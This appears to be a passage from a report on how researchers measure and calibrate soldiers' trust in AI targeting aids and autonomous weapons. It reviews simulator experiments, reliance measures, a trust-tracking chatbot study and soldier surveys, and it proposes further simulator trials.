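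The tablet showed a confidence score for each contact. The experimenters told participants to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, and they controlled whether the scores were right. Participants could check the data from individual aircraft, and after each decision they learned whether they had been correct. During the mission, they rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a widget that blinked if they hadn't used it for 45 seconds. Hartzler, Scielzo and Kohn had tested this rating in an earlier study.

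Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were good or started out good, and 2.37 in the two where they were bad or started out bad. Participants also followed more recommendations and classified more contacts correctly in the higher-trust missions. First impressions seemed to last, because trust didn't change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission. That would be a failure of calibration, and it would be dangerous if a system worked well until an enemy used countermeasures against it.

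In the report of this experiment, the table and the text differ on which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions. The text fits the results better, because according to the table, one of the missions with high trust had no accurate recommendations. The finding about first impressions depends on the text being correct.

According to the text, the recommendations were right 80% of the time in the better pair of missions and 20% in the worse pair. Converting the five-point trust scale to run from 0 to 100 gives trust scores of about 70 and 34. These scores are comparable with the percentages only if a person who taps 4 expects the system to be right three times in four, which nobody has shown. If that were true, participants would seem to undertrust the good system slightly and overtrust the bad one. This experiment, too, therefore shows that trust moves in the right direction,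 but not whether it moves far enough.

The soldier study has an advantage in realism because the Army laboratory worked with soldiers during their own exercises. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers, and few that recruited experts. More recently, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested over-reliance on algorithms and aversion to them among West Point cadets, who are closer to the intended users than online volunteers but still in training. Ideally, a later study would combine the Army laboratory's setting with CAE's control over accuracy.

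### Asking operators and watching them

Watching what people do avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. Eighteen of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed compared people's reliance on a system with the ideal amount. In one of these experiments, participants searching images for dangerous vehicles could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. Because the researchers knew how reliable the aid was and rewarded both speed and accuracy, they could work out how many images a participant should delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust.

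This measures the direction and size of the error, which a trust score can't. But people may delegate because they are tired or busy. Low reliance is also hard to interpret. In an earlier Army study, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, crews often met the gunnery standards, reported low to moderate trust, and chose to do many tasks by hand even after substantial training. Their reported trust matched their behavior, but the technology was new to them and early in its development, so they may have lacked practice with it or may have been right not to rely on it.

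Trust scores don't always match behavior, either. In the CAE experiment, participants' trust ratings during the mission had no significant correlation with how well they classified contacts or how often they followed recommendations. The longer questionnaire after each mission correlated with both, but only moderately (0.41 and 0.48). Scielzo and Lin also tried measuring heart rate with wristbands, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with them and much of the data was lost. Heart rate changed slightly around the time participants learned whether they had been right, which could reflect excitement or stress as easily as trust.

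Some researchers want to track trust continuously and have the system respond when trust drifts. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that does this. The study logged 144 steps with 15 people doing hiring, financial and legal tasks. The software estimated human trust mainly from whether a person accepted each answer, plus some ratings. It estimated trustworthiness from a general benchmark score, which hidden researchers then adjusted as they added flaws or corrections. If the two estimates were too far apart, the software reported overtrust or undertrust.

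All 15 sessions began in "undertrust", before anyone had used the chatbot, because its benchmark score of 0.925 was higher than any of the starting scores from the trust questionnaire, which averaged 0.658. Later, in 16 of the 25 cases where the chatbot's trustworthiness score fell, the estimate of the person's trust didn't change. The person may have missed the flaw, or the estimate may have been too crude to reflect their doubts. Ding and colleagues conclude that the gap between two such scores is not enough on its own, and that a system needs to keep the evidence behind each score. Comparing a weapon's score from a test range with a soldier's questionnaire score could produce the same false sign of undertrust.

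Soldiers have asked for evidence of this kind. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four other surveys from the Army laboratory, with between 10 and 140 respondents each. Respondents wanted success and failure rates from similar past missions, test results from disinterested third parties, and direct experience of the weapon in bad conditions. They didn't regard the machines as potential battle buddies, which is another reason to doubt the comparison at the center of the trust questionnaire. They also judged a weapon as a whole, including its battery, weight and ruggedness, so a low trust score may have little to do with the AI.

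In two of the surveys, soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. Their average answers were between 70% and 80%, but only 22 people took part in one survey and 10 in the other. A threshold like this protects a soldier only if the AI's confidence is accurate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In CAE's bad missions, the AI's confidence was deliberately inaccurate.

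The virtual environment is probably the best place for the laboratory to extend this work. The laboratory has already recorded reliance, performance and trust there for 26 soldiers. Engineers can set a simulated drone's success rate separately for day and night and run hundreds of trials without damaging equipment. Before each block of trials, the researchers could ask soldiers how many of 20 attempts they expect the drone to complete successfully, then offer them a manual alternative and record whether they choose it. The researchers would still need live exercises to test whether the results hold outside the simulator.
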